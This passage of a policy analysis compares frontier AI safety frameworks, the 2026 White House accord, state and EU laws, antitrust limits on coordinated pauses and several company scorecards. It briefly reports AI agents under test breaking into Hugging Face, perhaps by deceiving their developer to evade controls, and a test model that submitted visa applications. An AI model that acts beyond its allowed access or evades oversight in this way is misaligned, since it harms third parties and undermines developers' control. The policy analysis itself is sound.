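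Banks organise risk control in much the same way. The people who make loans manage the risk first, a separate team checks them, auditors check both, and the board oversees everyone. Under such a system, an alert like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June would have been ignored only if several groups with different bosses had all let it pass. But banks also have a regulator that can inspect all of these groups, and the accord doesn't provide for one.

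Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both have safety frameworks and both supply other developers with computing power. No Chinese company signed either.

The wording commits the signatories to very little. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies only "believe" each "should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, he writes, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

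Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Zuckerberg also called it a start, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The libertarian Cato Institute was more favourable than Martin. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions to answer.

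The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
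| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are much easier to check than the original text, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But the auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The published list doesn't set a date for finishing the audit, define an auditor's qualifications, or specify whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could meet the deadline by hiring specialists to attack its monitors for three months, or by hiring accountants to confirm that its safety team meets every week.

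In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which is hard to distinguish from binding when there is no penalty.

The government has other ways to pressure a company. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The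 group discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

A company might well fear such a group, especially after export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, but a rule works better when a company knows in advance the penalty for breaking it. If an official can ignore one missed deadline and punish another, a developer may put more effort into staying on good terms with the official than into its safety controls.

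In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and they are too general for an auditor to test.

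### A planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a more permanent arrangement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

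Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The administration then told the three companies to agree within the industry first. They decided to go ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

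Under the September plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation would address a gap in the White House accord, which requires an auditor but doesn't define one. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing for the US government, though some members doubted that it has the resources to keep up.

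The planners also had not settled which developers would be members. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would decide which models to assess.

The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Candidates for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

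The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA's powers depend heavily on law, which generally requires firms that buy and sell securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm loses the right to carry on that business. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry.

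By law, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. This makes it harder for large brokers to write rules that suit only themselves.

A voluntary AI authority would have no supervisor and no power to enforce its decisions. If it told a member to delay a model for two months, and the member expected to earn $500 million from the model in that time, the member could resign and release it. The authority could rely only on its reputation, unless hospitals, insurers or government buyers refused to use models without its approval. Losing a market can hurt a company more than a fine, and buyers could impose this condition, since many already demand security certificates that no law requires.

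Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Cohere would benefit from weaker rules, since its framework has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for stopping. Even so, a standard could shut out small developers without making anyone safer. For example, requiring a permanent monitoring team of 100 people for approval would exclude a start-up with 80 staff but cost Google relatively little. Requiring instead that monitors catch a certain share of planted attacks would let the start-up find a cheaper way to comply.

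### How California turns a framework into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but it doesn't specify where they must put their capability thresholds or how strong a filter must be. If a company promises to review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house and then skips the review, the attorney general can sue.

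The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, which are of limited help so far. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a 2025 comparison of the two, concludes that international standards are systematic but often abstract, and that they were not written with frontier AI in mind.

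The act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and no OpenAI weights were stolen. Read literally, the definition would probably cover the break-in only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the law excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out.

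Because the duty depends on what the company has written, a detailed promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A company that promises to test "every three months" breaks the law if it is late, while one that promises to test "regularly" may not. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks without the state's permission, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

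The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to figures from its leaked share prospectus cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. That is about $1 million every two hours. Bad publicity, several violations at once or evidence that comes out in court could cost far more.

Private lawsuits add to the pressure on companies, though SB 53 leaves enforcement of its penalties to the attorney general. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

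### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers that break them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

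The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and send the Office a report on each model before release. The company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them. It must normally use independent external evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Deadlines for a first incident report range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

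Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can question whether a company's safeguards are good enough, not just whether the company followed its own document. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its fines are much larger too. A fine of 3% of yearly turnover is about 11 days' revenue, which for Anthropic in 2025 would have been $138 million. But these powers were only four months old in December 2026, and a regulator that depends mainly on a company's own reports may find it hard to prove that a safeguard was inadequate.

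### One company, two sets of law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework reflects both laws. Its 50-death threshold for severe harm follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers manipulation and loss of control, which the European code requires every signatory to assess, along with cyberattacks and weapons. Regulation therefore led OpenAI to document risks, such as manipulation, that it had not chosen to track under its Preparedness Framework.

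The two laws can apply to different models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would be above the European threshold but below the Californian one. OpenAI can address these differences more easily in a separate document than by rewriting its main policy each time a law changes.

Having two documents also makes it unclear which promises OpenAI is legally required to keep. California requires a company to follow its own "frontier AI framework". If that means only the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without breaching this duty, though it could still be liable for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about how closely the two documents are connected, but a company could settle the matter by stating in both which promises it accepts as legally binding.

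### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law. It lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, so officials with a permanent interest in the subject will read what companies send.

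California's and New York's rules are similar enough that a company can meet both with nearly the same framework. A state legislature can therefore set something close to a national rule unless Congress overrides it, which Congress has considered doing more than once.

No comparable federal law exists. A June 2026 executive order lets developers give national security agencies 30 days to examine their most cyber-capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government could still act after a launch, and that same month it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released.

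OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the day after the order. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft Great American AI Act, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a regulator that would set minimum standards for companies' published frameworks, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the standards could never be lowered once set. The government could also act in an emergency that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review.

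A rule against lowering standards would stop companies from weakening their frameworks together under competitive pressure, but it could also preserve mistakes. For example, if new models learned to recognise a required test, the test would become useless, yet companies might have to keep running it unless the law allowed an equally protective replacement.

In December, Bill Gates sent Congress a seven-point plan that includes a separate AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures, LaCasse reports. The Congress that meets in January will have a Democratic majority and may be more receptive. But Trump has so far opposed new federal rules and could veto them.

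### When cooperation becomes collusion

A joint slowdown is an agreement between rivals to compete less, which competition law is meant to prevent. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU's main competition rule specifically mentions agreements that limit or control "technical development".

A company that acts alone faces little legal risk. Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on a promise from anyone else. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to wait the same six weeks, the delay would have been much harder to defend legally. The table gives a rough guide to the risk of four kinds of cooperation.

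| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans | Each still decides what to do |
| Publish a common safety test that anyone can use | Usually low | Courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition |
| Release no model that fails the test | Higher | The agreement can keep products off the market |
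| Stop training for six weeks | Highest | The agreement directly limits output and technical progress |

AI companies that agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies could make a better case, because they would be limiting a specific danger rather than protecting their fees. But they would still be arguing that competition is dangerous, which is close to the argument the Court rejected.

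Regulators have also pursued companies for delaying technology together. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A court might well distinguish these cases from an agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous technology, since the carmakers held back a protective one. But it would still have to decide whether the delay was for safety or to give competitors time to catch up with the leader.

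A different risk with a standards body is that companies may use it to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under competition law. If a few developers of closed models wrote a standard that no open-weight model could meet, their rivals would make the same complaint. The complaint would fail only if the developers could show that their safety reasons were sound and the process was fair.

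Martin thinks the White House accord could plausibly signal that federal competition authorities would not act against companies, but companies would be unwise to rely on this. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew of their scheme or tacitly approved it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

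Amodei proposes that the government waive competition law so that developers can work together on safety. A broad waiver would give the largest companies an excuse to discuss almost anything. A narrower one could cover only named measures, such as a common minimum for monitoring, and expire after two years. It could also require a government observer at meetings and bar discussion of prices, customers and release dates.

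Companies already have more limited ways to reduce the legal risk under competition law. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Standards bodies that register under a federal law on joint research face ordinary rather than triple damages in competition lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against competition claims.

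*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) compares several ways for developers to pause together when one of their models turns out to be dangerous. In the loosest version, each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In others, companies sign an agreement or share an auditor whose findings trigger the pause. In the strictest, the law requires it. A legal requirement largely avoids problems with competition law, because a company that obeys it hasn't made a deal with its rivals. It is also the slowest to arrange, which matters if the danger may come within months.

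### Chinese developers

A common American rule would still leave out many of the world's most widely used open-weight models. According to a UK government press release from May 2024, the few Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but in December 2024 they were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test and red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' abilities and limits, and support research on frontier risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a good deal of overlap with the promises of American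 developers.

The overlap is greatest on general practice. The Chinese commitments did not ask companies to publish capability thresholds or state when they would stop, so an outsider could not use them to predict whether DeepSeek would withhold a model. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI, is closer to a Western framework. It sets warning levels and red lines for severe risks. It is evidence that Chinese researchers use the same concepts, but it doesn't bind the companies.

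Chinese companies face binding rules at home. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules deal mainly with content, personal data and political stability, so a model could pass every check on forbidden speech and still help someone hack into a power company.

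European law applies to Chinese models offered in the EU, but a capable one may fall below the law's computing threshold. A common estimate of training computing is six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold if it judges the model capable enough. California's act has no such option, so a very efficient developer could publish a frontier-level model there without having to write a framework.

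## How much the frameworks commit companies to, and whether promises were kept

A regulator or customer can hold a company to its framework only where the company has promised something definite. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, measured how much the twelve companies with frameworks had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored Anthropic highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

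### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI compared each framework with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting a risk tolerance and thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). Individual criteria carry different weights, but the four groups count equally.

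Each criterion has a checklist. To do well on risk tolerance, for example, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, though for one of the criteria it can use a scenario instead of a number. A company scores 0% if it doesn't mention a subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 25% if it covers it partially with few details. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Writing "we will" earns more credit than writing "we may consider".

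SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so a company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can point to the passage in dispute.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
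|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
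| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of each | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

### What the best existing promises add up to

For the last row of the table, SaferAI combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the best promises would score 54%, three times the median. Each of these promises has already been published by some company, so the others can't easily argue that nobody could write them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. For example, Amazon gives the most detail on protecting weights, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

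It is less clear whether one company could keep all these promises. A developer far behind the frontier can easily make an ambitious promise about dangerous models because it may never build one. The method also tends to score the imaginary company a little too high, because the highest of twelve scores is often one where the scorers were too generous. Even a score of 54% leaves nearly half of SaferAI's standard that no company has promised to meet.

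Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the median is 20% and the best promises add up to 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies can copy these roles. In risk analysis, the best promises add up to only 39%, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet.

### What nearly every framework lacks

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored 10% or less. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a team effort to spot new categories, and the company described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta has the best plan for adding a new risk once someone finds it, but its process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, which could be late.

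All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. xAI came closer than most to a definite figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but had no equivalent for loss of control. No company combined a severity with a probability or explained how it had decided what level of risk was acceptable. None set a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, for its safeguards against misuse.

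Companies offered the least on loss of control. The median score for measures against it was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI listed properties that would make a misaligned model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, while Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". This is honest, since researchers haven't solved the problem, but it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a company will be ready when it trains a model that needs such measures.

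### Wording that an outsider can check

The table sets firmer and looser wording side by side. In four of the six rows, the same company wrote both versions, and the looser one came later.

| Subject | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Google DeepMind, version 2: for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024 | Google DeepMind, version 3: faster than "historical rates" |
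| Updating a safety case | Google DeepMind, version 2: it "will be updated" | Google DeepMind, version 3: it "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews it | Google DeepMind, version 2: three named councils | Google DeepMind, version 3: the "appropriate governance function" |
| Telling the police about a threat | xAI, February 2025: "immediately" | xAI, August 2025: "we may notify" |
| Outside audits | G42: every year | Meta: may involve outside experts |
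| Severe harm | xAI: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Google DeepMind: "heightened risk of severe harm" |

Under the earlier wording, a journalist could ask xAI what date it had told the police, but under the later wording xAI could answer that it had considered telling them and decided against it.

SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. There could be good reasons for them, since a figure such as "twice the pace" may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause on its own, so critics could at least dispute its reasons. SaferAI also objects to clauses that depend on what competitors do.

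Discretion can be justified, since a company that is still learning how to test for dangerous abilities needs room to change its methods. SaferAI concludes that the frameworks are currently better suited to this kind of internal learning than to outside accountability. That is a problem because California and the EU now use them for accountability.

### Who inside the company can object

Most companies explain how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for this. Far fewer assign anyone to challenge the decision.

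Only Anthropic describes a senior risk officer in any detail. Its policy has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version, according to GovAI. The officer approves training and release decisions, but SaferAI couldn't tell whether the job is to make those decisions or to question them, and someone who does both is a weak check. Eight companies scored 0% for having a risk officer, and only G42 had a formal committee of managers for AI risk.

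OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but 50% for having someone who can challenge management, because its leaders can decide without the group. A board committee can reverse the leaders' decisions. Naver also gives its board the final say. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds oversight from outside the board, which no other company clearly has.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. An internal auditor could check whether engineers had run the tests the framework requires, before the company tells the public that they had. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but it's unclear whether its auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

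Some of these scores should improve if companies carry out the White House accord and write the results into their frameworks. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA included an internal audit, but all three companies have now agreed to set up an internal team to oversee safety.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI judged companies' written frameworks, so a careful company would do badly if its framework was short, and a careless one could do well with a detailed framework. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. SaferAI also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

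Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Rankings also vary with the method. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers conduct and research as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind.

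SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third in SaferAI's study, and the study disclosed this. Three of the study's six authors had also helped design the risk management model behind the criteria. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, which is a good defence against bias, but another organisation would have to redo the scoring to find out how much these connections affected the results.

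The comparison with older industries is harsh, and SaferAI calls its own criteria an aspirational benchmark, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it needs. But these companies say their models could contribute to thousands of deaths, so it is fair to compare them with other industries that could cause such harm.

The study also predates the 2026 revisions; for example, it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The next table gives estimates of how the new documents would score under the original study's criteria.

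| Company | Change in its framework | Probable effect on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone and its fixed list of required safeguards | Lower on halting development and specifying safeguards |
| Anthropic | Added regular risk reports and let outside reviewers publish criticism | Higher on openness and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Added a lower capability level beneath its main thresholds | Higher on thresholds, where having mostly single levels cost it marks |
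| Meta | Added loss of control and example pass marks for tests, and dropped the "uniquely enable" condition | Higher on identifying and analysing risks |
| OpenAI | Added a second document that covers manipulation and sets tiers for loss of control | Higher on identifying risks, if SaferAI counted both documents |
| xAI | Rewrote its framework under a California law that requires it to describe weight security | Higher on weight security, where it scored 0% |

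Anthropic's total score could rise or fall. OpenAI's might stay the same, because its *Preparedness Framework* hasn't changed since the study, and SaferAI scored only the more comprehensive framework when Anthropic had two in December 2025.

### The 2023 White House pledges

Sixteen companies made the eight White House commitments, the last being Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check what the companies had done. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

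Companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Those six were also among the first companies to sign, so membership may have had little effect on their scores.

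Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92%, but many got these points automatically because they had no image or audio models. Companies that had such models averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none of the others got more than two of the three available points. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average would be just 21% even if the other five companies all got two points.

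These scores mainly measure what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept several promises in private and got no credit. Security teams also have good reason not to publish their defences. In other ways, the scoring was lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

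The commitments were hard to score. Two researchers working separately disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, which the whole team then settled by discussion. If people who study the pledges full-time can't agree on whether a company has kept them, the public is unlikely to be able to tell. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments. The 2026 accord requires a published plan for safety controls but does not yet require a published account of the results.

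### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, incidents, whistleblowing and lobbying. The table compares these grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Company | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety framework, 2026 |
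|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | – | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its underlying score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 out of 4.3. xAI's score fell much more, from 1.17 to 0.65. This was also the first time xAI hadn't answered the institute's survey.

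Meta's better framework grade fits the estimate above. Google DeepMind's grade fell even though its framework now covers more. The reviewers had other complaints, including that outsiders could not tell which body could stop a release independently of the executives.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) sees this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same edition, so the reviewers must have given its other changes more weight.

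The grades depend more on judgement than SaferAI's scores do. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute kept individual grades confidential. Some indicators also partly measure agreement with the institute, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D- for their frameworks without having published one, largely because of Chinese regulation.

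The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR had an advantage here when it reviewed Anthropic, because it could read non-public examples.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. New York Times reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), the employees said the company added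 no further security measures.

Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had also dismissed them at first when they reported flaws that exposed staff messages, internal code and users' chats. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development.

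The emails are good evidence that executives knew of the concern, but we have only the two employees' word that nothing changed afterwards. Even if they are right, OpenAI may not have broken its *Preparedness Framework*, because the rules on safeguards during development applied mainly to Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet announced any. A study that checked whether OpenAI kept its written promises could therefore have missed the problem.

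An internal reporting channel doesn't help much if the people who receive the reports are also responsible for the launch date. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer made most day-to-day security decisions. SaferAI had given OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but didn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on the same measure. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October accuse it of punishing people for being outspoken, which OpenAI denies.

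Five people told reporters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

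Those warnings drew more attention after October, when federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found no public sign that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI did find the device, and a spokeswoman said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

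In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a security sprint (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). Both steps came after the attack on Hugging Face, and years after the earliest warnings that the former employees describe.
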